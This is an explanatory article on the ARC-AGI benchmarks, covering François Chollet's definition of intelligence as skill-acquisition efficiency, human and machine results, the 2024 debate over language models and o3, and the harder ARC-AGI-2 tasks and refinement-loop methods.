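# ARC-AGI and François Chollet's view of intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills

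## Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence and the puzzles built on it

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of three benchmarks for AI systems. Each consists of small visual tasks that people can solve without special knowledge, and the solver has to work out each task's rule. François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, released the first benchmark in 2019. He and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, later set up the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that maintains the series and runs competitions on it.

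As of December 2026, the best systems score above 90% on all three ARC-AGI benchmarks, although on ARC-AGI-3 they do so under only one of the two official test conditions. Whether these scores are evidence of general intelligence depends on how one defines intelligence. Chollet built the puzzles to go with the definition he gave in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper that begins by criticizing how AI researchers had measured progress.

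AI researchers had mostly measured skill, meaning how well a system performs a given task, however it came to do so. Chess is the standard example. A person who plays chess well has had to learn the game in a limited number of hours, with a brain that evolution did not prepare for it, so their skill is fair evidence of a wider ability to learn. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess because its engineers had built in that ability. It could do nothing else, and in Chollet's telling the victory taught researchers very little about human cognition. He argues that a developer can raise a system's skill at a fixed task by adding priors (knowledge that the system has before it starts learning the task) or training data. Given enough of either, the final score no longer reflects how well the system copes with anything new.

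Chollet sorts generalization, the ability to handle new things, into levels. A program that plays noughts and crosses by going through every possible position does not generalize at all, because no position is new to it. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs shows local generalization, because the photographs come from the same source as its training pictures. Broad generalization means handling situations that the developers did not foresee, within a wide category of related tasks. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalization extends to kinds of task that nobody specified in advance, and humans are the model for it. In 2019 Chollet placed existing AI at the local level. He also insisted that a task should be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, since otherwise the developers can do the generalizing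 themselves and write the result into the code.

### The formula

From this Chollet arrives at his definition. Intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains for the built-in knowledge and experience it uses, over some stated range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation, the measure is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ w_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

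Here *T* is a task, and *w* is the value that the evaluator places on reaching a chosen level of skill at it. *C* is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of that curriculum. The most important part is the fraction, which has generalization difficulty (*GD*) in the numerator and the system's priors (*P*) and experience (*E*) in the denominator.

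All three are amounts of information, which Chollet measures using algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that defines an object's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. *H(s)* is that length for an object *s*, and *H(s | r)* is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* given *r* as input. *H(s | r)* is small if *r* contains most of the information needed to produce *s*. *Sol* is the shortest program that solves the task at the required level of skill. The three terms are defined as follows.

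- Generalization difficulty is *H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)*, where *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training material alone. It is the share of the real solution that one still has to find after fitting the training examples in the simplest way. (Chollet's prose at one point calls it the share that the training solution explains, which is the reverse. Only the formula's version makes harder tasks come out with higher numbers.)
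- Priors are *(H(Sol) − H(Sol | system at the start)) / H(Sol)*, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience is a running total. At each step of training one asks how much the new data would shorten the remaining description of the solution, given what the system already contains, then adds up the answers and divides by *H(Sol)*.

Under Chollet's definition of experience, irrelevant data doesn't count against a system, but relevant data that the system fails to learn from counts again when the data reappears. An inefficient learner therefore accumulates a large total of experience.

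Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.5, and both begin with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.25. The second needs experience of 0.8, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. An ordinary benchmark would score them equally. A third system with priors of 0.8 and experience of 0.2 would also get 0.5, because the formula counts what the developer supplies as code the same as what the developer supplies as data. If the simplest solution that fits the training examples already solves the task, the difficulty is close to zero, so even perfect performance adds almost nothing. The formula leaves out computing time, energy and money, though Chollet mentions them as other kinds of efficiency that one could add.

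### The puzzles

The benchmark that Chollet published with the definition, now known as ARC-AGI-1, tries to hold these quantities steady by design rather than calculate them. Each task comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. Each follows its own logic, and some tasks stay unpublished, which is meant to keep generalization difficulty high. The only priors the tasks are supposed to need are core knowledge, the basic notions that people have from early childhood. Chollet took this idea from developmental psychology, especially Elizabeth Spelke's work, and lists four kinds: that objects hold together and persist, that some objects pursue goals, that small numbers can be counted and compared, and that shapes have simple geometric relations such as symmetry or being inside one another. He deliberately left out language and facts about the world.

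In each task, the solver sees several pairs of input and output grids, typically three. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and every cell has one of ten colours. A hidden rule turns each input into its output. The solver then gets one or more new inputs and has to draw each output from scratch, choosing its size and getting every cell right. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts. The later competitions allow two (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024, *ARC Prize 2024*).

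*Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021), the first study of how people solve these puzzles, used one of the simplest tasks as its tutorial. The input grid contains a red line and a cyan line. In the output, the red line has grown sideways, the cyan line has grown vertically, and the cell where they now cross is yellow. A single pair would not show whether the directions depend on the lines' colours or their positions, so the solver sees further pairs to settle such doubts. For the test input, the solver copies the grid, extends the red line sideways and the cyan line vertically, and colours the crossing yellow. This requires seeing a line as one object, telling horizontal from vertical, and understanding that two things can meet. Other tasks require more, such as counting the objects of each kind and returning the most common, or drawing a diagonal line that bounces off a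 red obstacle.

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks in four sets. Anyone can download the 400 training tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. The training tasks are easier and cover the full range of core knowledge. The semi-private set of 100 tasks is for commercial models that run over the internet. It has never been published, but every test sends the tasks to a company's servers, so they may leak. The private set of 100 tasks is for competition entries that run offline. Information about these tasks can still leak, because each score reveals a little about their contents, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organizers of four competitions returned about 10,000 scores on them.

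### How people and early machines did

The organizers describe the tasks as easy for humans. The evidence for that is more mixed than the phrase suggests.

| Study and tasks | People | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson and colleagues, 40 training tasks | 95 | not reported | not reported | 83.8% |
| LeGris and colleagues, 400 training tasks | 783 | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
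| LeGris and colleagues, 400 public evaluation tasks | 946 | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

In the larger study, *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $10 to try five tasks each, with no time limit. Under the two-attempt rule of the later competitions, the average worker solved about six in ten of the public evaluation tasks. A quarter of the people given those tasks dropped out before finishing all five, so the success rate with three attempts could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how the missing answers are treated. About ten people tried each task, and 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person.

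Only two people have taken the private set. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. The claim that "humans" score nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-1 therefore refers to those two testers, or to the best of ten. A machine that scored 65% on the public evaluation tasks would match an ordinary crowd worker.

Machines fell far short of that for years. The top score in the first public contest, held on the competition site Kaggle in 2020, was 20% on the private set. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. This is a crude form of program synthesis, the search for a short program that fits the examples and can then run on the new input. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. GPT-3, the large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) that OpenAI released the same year, scored 0% on the public evaluation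 tasks when researchers gave it the puzzles directly as a prompt. By the start of 2024, the best score on the private set was 33%.

Chollet and colleagues read this slow climb as a sign that progress toward general intelligence had stalled while companies built ever larger networks, but their own figures cast doubt on that reading. At least one 2020 entry had solved each task in a group making up 49% of the private set, and practically all of the entries used brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that a large part of the benchmark therefore gave no useful signal of progress toward AGI. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that the developers of the winning programs also admitted such methods were unlikely to generalize well. Johnson and colleagues ran the Kaggle winner on the same 40 training tasks as their human participants,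 and it solved 57.5% of them, compared with about 21% of the contest's test tasks.

The ARC score fits awkwardly with Chollet's definition because it does not account for prior knowledge. His formula would divide a program's achievement by what it already knew, and a program full of hand-written grid operations already knows a great deal about grid puzzles. On ARC, a score of 20 per cent counts the same whether it comes from a program that searches through hand-written operations or from a system that learned everything from three examples.

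### Objections to the definition

One cannot make the deduction by using the formula directly. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Gurevich (2024) points out that no computer program can calculate *H*, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. He also raises a less familiar problem, which is that the length of a shortest program depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because changing the language shifts all lengths by at most a constant. But generalization difficulty is a ratio of two lengths, and adding a constant to both changes the ratio. If the lengths are 1 and 100 in one language, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where both are a million greater, it is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or nearly 1, so the same task goes from almost trivial to about as hard as possible.

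Gurevich grants that one can use a single, sparse language throughout, although that does not solve the first problem. He concludes that Chollet's approach does not depend on the mathematics, which proves no theorems and is properly used as motivation. That seems right, and it weakens Chollet's position less than one might expect, because the case against measuring skill alone does not need the formula. It does remove the prospect of an exact number for anybody's intelligence.

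The dependence on a chosen language is a family trait. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey by Bennett, traces Chollet's formalism to an older one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter and calls both highly subjective for this reason. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and puts it like this:

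$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited. *V* is agent *π*'s expected reward in that environment. *K* is the same shortest-program length that Chollet writes as *H*. Each extra bit of *K* halves an environment's weight. This measure is also uncomputable.

Deep Blue has low intelligence under both definitions, but for different reasons. On Legg and Hutter's, it collects reward in one environment and fails in nearly all the others. On Chollet's, the reason is that its chess skill was built in. A machine whose makers had equipped it in advance for a huge variety of environments would score very well on Legg and Hutter's measure and poorly on Chollet's. Legg and Hutter's measure does reward fast learning, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward in the meantime, but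 it doesn't adjust for what the agent started with. They thought this was right, at least for computing resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

Chollet replies that a total of rewards still measures skill, only over more tasks, and can be raised in the same ways. He also disputes the word "universal". Legg and Hutter describe their measure as in no way anthropocentric, but Chollet holds that every intelligence, including the human kind, has a limited scope. For example, people are close to optimal at finding a short route through a set of points by eye, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a rule that goes to the farthest point each time. Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other when all possible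 problems count equally. That argument is weaker than the example, because Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. But if human ability is specialized, a test meant to compare machines with people has to stay within what people can do, so Chollet claims only to measure human-like intelligence.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that using humans as the yardstick makes the definition precise but anthropocentric, and that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning. The second objection is not quite fair, since the formula adds up experience however unevenly it arrives. The required level of skill does affect the comparison, though, because a system that learns the basics quickly and then slows down can beat a steadier learner at a low threshold but lose to it at a high one.

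*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) rejects the premise that intelligence requires learning. Its example is a language model with its internal settings frozen, which always answers correctly within some domain but can never learn anything again. The paper's definition counts this model as intelligent in that domain and treats the speed of acquiring skills as a separate dimension. Much of this is a disagreement over a word, but the substantive part is about how to predict what the frozen model will do outside its domain. Its record so far doesn't show this, and Chollet's measure would be useful here. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the strongest defence of Chollet's definition is that high scores on familiar kinds of task do not allow one to infer success on an unfamiliar kind.

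The same paper warns that ARC-AGI may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet had raised a similar concern in 2019. He acknowledged that he had not measured how much generalization the test tasks required, that nobody had yet shown that a good score predicted ability at anything else, and that the 1,000 tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. The brute-force results of 2020 confirmed the last of these weaknesses.

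A score also doesn't show efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for the benchmarks, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in cost-efficiency. The survey presents this as support for Chollet. It does support his general point that accuracy doesn't show what resources a system used, but the resource measured is money, which his formula leaves out. Figures for priors and experience would be closer to what the formula measures, but nobody outside the company has them for a commercial language model trained on a large part of the internet.

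The ARC Prize Foundation uses Chollet's idea without his formal mathematics. On its website, it rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, on the grounds that this measures skill rather than the learning of skills. Its own definition, given in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, is the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Chollet's definition treats intelligence as a matter of degree, while this one sets a threshold at human ability. ARC-AGI-1 could not show whether a system had reached that threshold. "Any skill" covers far more than grid puzzles, and comparing learning efficiency requires knowing how much experience the person and the machine each used, whereas ARC-AGI-1 recorded only whether the final grid was right. In its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation said it expected ARC-AGI-3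 to allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency, seven years after Chollet proposed his definition.

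## The 2024 dispute over language models, and OpenAI's o3

By 2024, large language models (LLMs) did well on most tests researchers gave them, but not on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model that year, solved about 5% of the tasks when researchers simply showed it the puzzles. Chollet's explanation for this led him to predict what kind of system would eventually succeed.

### Chollet's case for program synthesis

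Chollet makes the argument most fully in a talk, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), where he compares an LLM to a database of small programs. Each program is a function, learned in training, that turns one pattern of text into another. The model has too few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to store every function separately, so it has to build new ones from pieces of old ones, which lets it generalize a little. A prompt works like a query that retrieves a stored program and applies it. If this is right, a bigger model does better in exams because it has stored more programs. It has gained skill, but it is no better at problems that none of its programs fit.

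His favourite example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Chollet said that LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at a shift of nine. A system that had learned the general method would handle every shift equally well.

Chollet thinks intelligence combines two ways of finding what things have in common. One compares them by overall similarity, which is the basis of perception and intuition, and neural networks are good at it. The other looks for an exact match in structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code carry out the same steps. For this he proposed discrete program search, which tries combinations of operations and had won the 2020 contest using operations on grids. The search can work from only two or three examples, but the number of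 combinations grows very quickly as programs get longer. Researchers who use it on ARC usually choose from 100 to 200 operations, such as mirroring a grid or recolouring an object. With 150 operations, there are about 506 million possible four-step programs. If a neural network could narrow each step down to five likely operations, only 625 programs would be left.

So Chollet's design is a program search guided by neural networks. In the tutorial puzzle, a red line grows sideways, a cyan line grows vertically, and the cell where they cross turns yellow. The search for a solution might go as follows.

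1. A neural network looks at the grids and divides them into objects, here two coloured lines.
2. Another network compares the inputs with the outputs and suggests likely operations. Extending a line would rank high, and counting objects would rank low.
3. The system applies a suggestion to the example inputs. A network judges whether the results are now closer to the example outputs, and if they aren't, the system backs up and tries something else.
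4. With the red line correct in every example, the search moves on to the cyan line and then the yellow cell.
5. Once the program reproduces every example output exactly, the system runs it on the test input.

Chollet also described a variant in which a network places grids on a kind of map, with similar grids close together. A straight line on the map from input to output would pass near other grids, which would suggest the steps in between. He said researchers had only begun to explore these ideas, but he expected a solution to ARC built on them within a few years.

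### The argument with Dwarkesh Patel

Chollet, then at Google, had already defended this view in June 2024 against the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel argued the case of researchers he had been talking to, who expected larger models to lead to AGI.

Patel's best counterexample was Gemini 1.5. Google had given the model a dictionary and a grammar book for a language that has fewer than 200 living speakers and was not in the model's training data, and the model could then translate into it. Chollet assumed that Gemini had reused a suitable template from its training data. If LLMs could really learn on the spot, he said, they would do well on ARC, where each puzzle takes far less knowledge than a language. The comparison with ARC is a fair challenge, but the template explanation is weak because one can say the same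 of any success. Patel complained later in the conversation that whenever a model dealt with something new, Chollet called it interpolation.

Chollet and Patel also disagreed about how different people are from LLMs. LLMs scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Chollet dismissed it as a memorization benchmark because a solver can match each question to a known template and fill in the numbers. Patel answered that children need years of drill too, and that nobody says a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorized algebra. Chollet granted that most of what people learn in school is memorization, but insisted that people can also cope when nothing in their memory fits.

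The dispute also covered grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples and, after much more training, starts to apply the general rule behind them. Chollet agreed that this was generalization and attributed it to compression, since a short rule carries over to new cases better than a long list of answers. But he maintained that fitting a curve to data could only produce local generalization.

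By this point, Chollet accepted that LLMs covered the early part of a spectrum of generalization, and many of the optimists accepted that bigger models alone would not be enough. They still disagreed about how hard the rest would be. Patel said the optimists wanted to add reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for chains of reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and thought this would take a couple of years. Chollet called the rest "the very hard and unobvious part".

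Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new. Patel asked whether a score of 80% on ARC within a year would mean that LLMs were on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, provided that nobody had trained the model on material designed to anticipate the test. He warned that one could always cheat by training a model on hundreds of millions of generated puzzles.

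In the same interview he said, without giving a basis for the figure, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He argued that it had led other companies to stop publishing their research, and that the excitement over LLMs had drawn money and people away from everything else.

### The ARC Prize

Chollet and Knoop also used the interview to launch the ARC Prize, a competition with just over $1 million in prizes. Knoop announced $500,000 for the first team to reach 85% on the private set, and smaller awards each year for the best scores and papers. Entries had 12 hours to solve 100 tasks, or about seven minutes per task, on a single graphics chip that was already old. They had no internet access, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4o, and winners had to publish their code. Chollet and Knoop wanted to reward efficiency and to bring back the open sharing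 of ideas that they thought the large companies had ended. A separate leaderboard, without prizes, accepted systems that ran online.

Knoop described 85% as the lower bound of average human performance. That figure came from the easier training tasks, and LeGris and colleagues later found that crowd workers solved about 60% of the public evaluation tasks in two attempts. The prize therefore required much better than ordinary performance.

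### Sampling thousands of programs

Within days Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had a result that both sides could cite as support. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes how he had the model write about 8,000 Python programs for each task. GPT-4o received the grids as images and text, with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and had to state the rule before writing code for it. Ordinary software then ran the first 5,000 or so programs on the task's examples and picked the 12 most promising. GPT-4o was shown their output and wrote about 3,000 corrected versions. The final answer came from a vote among the programs that reproduced all the examples.

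Greenblatt's method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks with three attempts, and 48% with two. Doubling the number of programs added about three percentage points. Corrections helped far more, raising the score from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that without them he would have needed 100,000 programs per task. He also found that GPT-4o could not reliably read the colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12, so some of its failures came from misreading the grids. A smaller version, with 2,048 programs per task, scored 43% on the semi-private set.

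Greenblatt argued that three claims could no longer all be true: solving half of ARC takes at least a little learning during the task, picking the best of several thousand programs does not count as learning, and LLMs never learn while in use. He rejected the third. Nobody would find the right program among 6,000 random Python programs, so GPT-4o must have worked out much of the rule from the examples. This seems right to me as far as it goes, though he added that the learning was weak, since he needed thousands of tries. He expected ARC to be one of many benchmarks that scaling would solve.

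Chollet could also claim the result as support for his view, since a Python interpreter had checked the programs against the examples. He had already told Patel that giving an LLM a code interpreter was legitimate, and that the winners would combine deep learning with program search. Other readers objected that Greenblatt had studied the benchmark and designed the procedure, so much of the intelligence was his. Chollet had warned about this in his 2019 paper. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating ARC this way would take more than 100 million programs per task.

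### Training on the test puzzle

The leaders of the 2024 competition used a different method, test-time training, which Jack Cole of the team MindsAI had pioneered. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, but in test-time training the system adjusts them separately for each puzzle. A typical procedure hides the output of one example, trains the model to predict it from the others, and repeats this with a different example. Since three examples are very few, the system makes more by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. It then answers the real test input.

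In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), Cole and his colleague Osman also describe a voting method. The model solves many altered copies of a puzzle, then the software reverses the alteration in each answer and picks the most common answer. Voting improved accuracy by up to 260%, and test-time training improved it by up to a further 300%. They concluded that broad perceptual reasoning, which deep learning provides, mattered more than methods of logical inference.

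MindsAI had the highest score of the 2024 competition, 55.5% on the private set, which was still far below 85%. It did not release its code, so it won no prize. First prize went to a team called the ARChitects, with 53.5%. ARC Prize reported that researchers from MIT and Cornell reached 47.5% on the semi-private set with test-time training.

Chollet counted Cole's method as program synthesis too. He told Patel that classical search combines a hundred or so simple operations in long sequences, while Cole's method combines millions of learned pieces in very short ones. He also pointed out that Cole's model had trained on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles, which a five-year-old doesn't need, and that without test-time training it would have scored 1% or 2%. That low score is good evidence for his view that a frozen model was missing something, but much weaker evidence that the missing part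 had to be a search through programs.

### o3

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary LLM from Anthropic. In October Knoop said the solution to the ARC Prize would come from an outsider, not from a commercial lab training massive models. About eight weeks later OpenAI announced o3.

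Chollet reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with six attempts at each task. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computing power, it scored 87.5%. At the prices ARC Prize now uses, the smaller run cost about $26 per task and the larger one $4,560. A person would do a task for about $5.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set. This broke no rule, since those tasks exist for training. But nobody outside the company tested a version without that training, and OpenAI gave no further details, so it is impossible to say whether o3 met the condition Chollet set in June. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist quoted in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, called the score a very impressive leap but raised the same doubt about practice on ARC problems.

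The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned only 37 of 100 answers. These were 82% correct, but answers to easier tasks tended to come back first, so ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard. OpenAI said that the released o3 was a different model, with less computing power per question, no direct training on ARC and extra tuning for chat. Any of these could explain the drop. Even so, 53% was well above the roughly 30% where earlier models that wrote a single chain of thought had levelled off, so training on ARC tasks cannot account for all of the progress.

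### What kind of success it was

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that it was "capable of adapting to tasks it has never encountered before". He had said in June that this kind of adaptation would change his mind, and it partly did. He still denied that o3 was AGI. Even in the larger run, o3 failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find very easy, and he expected it to score under 30% on the harder benchmark he was preparing. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

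Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while a second model judged which were promising. On this view, a chain of thought is a program written in English, and o3 performs a form of the guided program search he had recommended. He acknowledged that English instructions, unlike code, cannot be run and checked exactly against the examples. He also thought that o3 depended on chains of thought labelled by human experts, so it could not teach itself as a chess program can.

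Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, saw this search as a reason to think less of o3. They argue that every ARC task can be solved by combining operations from a small, finite set, and that the solver can test a rule on the examples before submitting an answer, so it can succeed by trying enormous numbers of combinations. Most problems outside the benchmark don't allow this. For example, pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. They conclude that o3's score was due to knowledge and computing power, not intelligence.

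Their criticism of the benchmark is sound, and the results of 2020 had already shown that brute force could solve about half of it. The criticism is much less convincing as a description of o3. Dividing the published token counts (a token is a short piece of text) by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs. The larger run therefore made more attempts of the same length, and the extra computing added only 12 points to the 75.7% that six attempts had produced. A text of that length has room for a fair number of hypotheses about a puzzle, but not for millions, and Greenblatt's 8,000 programs per task had got GPT-4o only to 50%. This suggests that o3's guesses were far better than those of earlier models, whatever its method.

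Others took the score as a victory for LLMs. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022), in a passage added after o3's announcement, says the model had "cemented itself as, at least, a form of AGI". A score on grid puzzles can't support that claim. Greenblatt was more measured, and thought his June predictions had held up well and had perhaps been too cautious. But if "scale" means training the same kind of model on more data, scale had not solved ARC. That approach had taken OpenAI's scores from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o in four years.

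The evidence best fits the optimists' position, as Patel had reported it in June, that the way forward was to add reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning to a large LLM and give it longer to work on each problem. As far as is known, the o-series closely matches this description, and o3 followed six months later. Chollet was right that a model had to do something new while working on each task, but he overestimated how difficult that would be to add. His claim that o3 "proves that architecture is everything" goes too far, because he did not know its architecture and the improvement may have come from the training.

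Whether o3 confirms the need for program synthesis depends on how broadly one defines the term. By the end of 2024 Chollet had applied it to Python code, to adjusting a network's parameters and to reasoning in English, and it is hard to think of a successful system that this usage would exclude. Later results on ARC-AGI-1 suggest that the form of the program matters little. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a system that scored 77.1%, at about $2.56 per task, by having an LLM write programs and keep the useful ones. Another developer, Jeremy Berman, replaced Python with English instructions and reached 79.6%.

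Chollet continued to back the narrower idea. In January 2025, less than four weeks after the o3 announcement, he and Knoop launched Ndea, a company to develop program synthesis guided by deep learning. It aims to build AI that learns at least as efficiently as people do. In The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*, Chollet gives the company "a small but real chance" of succeeding.

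## ARC-AGI-2: harder puzzles and the methods that solved them

Chollet and his colleagues began designing a harder set of puzzles in late 2021. The ARC Prize Foundation released it as ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after OpenAI announced o3. The format is the same, but the tasks are longer and more intricate, mainly because brute-force search had solved so much of the first benchmark.

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning. This is one reason the benchmark was open to brute-force search, since longer programs are far harder to find. The tasks described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) therefore have larger grids, more objects and several interacting rules. In some tasks, each step depends on the result of the one before. In others, how a rule applies depends on context. For example, the colour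 of a shape's outline can determine whether the solver stacks it on the left or the right.

One type of task makes the solver work out what a symbol means. In an example from the paper, the grid contains coloured rectangles with holes and other shapes with holes. The rectangles are a key, so the solver has to count the holes in each shape, find the rectangle with the same number and give the shape that rectangle's colour. Counting and recolouring are easy, but it is hard to realize that the rectangles stand for something, which the solver can learn only from the examples.

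### People and machines on the new tasks

The Foundation also wanted better evidence that people could do the tasks. Between November 2024 and May 2025 it tested 407 members of the public in a conference room, paying them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes and another $5 for each task they solved. The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and got 62% right, typically in a little over two minutes. None of the traits the Foundation recorded, including occupation and experience with programming or mathematics, clearly predicted who would do well.

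A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. The Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore partly reflects how the tasks were selected. On the selected tasks, Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results were averaged by task. These figures may slightly understate human ability, because looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. Their paper gives an average time of 2.7 minutes per task, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives about five minutes for ARC-AGI-2 and 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

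The first AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 were very low. In May 2025 the released version of o3, at its medium setting, scored 3.0% on the semi-private set, down from 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet had predicted that o3 would score below 30%. The ARChitects' prize-winning system from 2024 fell from 56.0% to 2.5%, and the brute-force program that won in 2020 fell from 17.0% to 1.6%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. Long reasoning, test-time training and brute-force search had evidently all gained most of their points on simpler puzzles.

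### From 3% to above 90%

The Foundation's leaderboard plots each score against its cost per task, so readers can see when a system needed expensive computing to reach a high score. These are some of the main results since then:

| Date | System | Score | Test set | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | semi-private | not listed |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.03% | private, offline | $0.20 |
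| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | semi-private | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | semi-private | about $31 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | semi-private | not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | semi-private | not listed |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | 91.25% | private, offline | not listed |

The 2025 competition offered $700,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private set, and nobody came close. Two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won the competition as team NVARC. They trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters on millions of grid puzzles, most of them variations on synthetic puzzles, and then trained it again on each test puzzle, as the ARChitects had done in 2024.

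Commercial models soon overtook them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Nine entries between September and November 2026 have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the older benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading models. Comparing scores on the two benchmarks is still informative for weaker models. Reflection's Beam 1.0, for example, scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in October 2026 but only 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

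### How a refinement loop works

Much of the progress in 2025 came from refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it against feedback and improves it. Greenblatt's 2024 approach of correcting programs was an early example. Poetiq, a small AI company, built a loop around commercial models. Such a loop might work on the puzzle with the holes as follows.

1. The system shows an LLM the example grids and asks for a program that turns each input into its output. The first program gives every shape the colour of the nearest rectangle.
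2. Ordinary software runs the program on the example inputs and compares the results with the known outputs.
3. The system tells the LLM which cells are wrong. A shape with two holes has taken its colour from a nearby rectangle with three, which is a clue that distance is not what matters.
4. The LLM revises the program to match the number of holes. The cycle repeats until a program reproduces every example or the budget runs out.
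5. The system runs the final program on the test input. As The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains, Poetiq combines several independent runs to make the answer more reliable.

The example pairs make this possible because they provide a ready-made, exact check on each program. But as Nguyen and Trinh (2026) point out in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, a program can reproduce every example and still fail on the test input, because more than one rule may fit the examples.

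Other versions evolve a population of candidate solutions. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 29.4% for Berman's system, which writes its solutions in English, and 26.0% for Eric Pang's, which writes them in Python.

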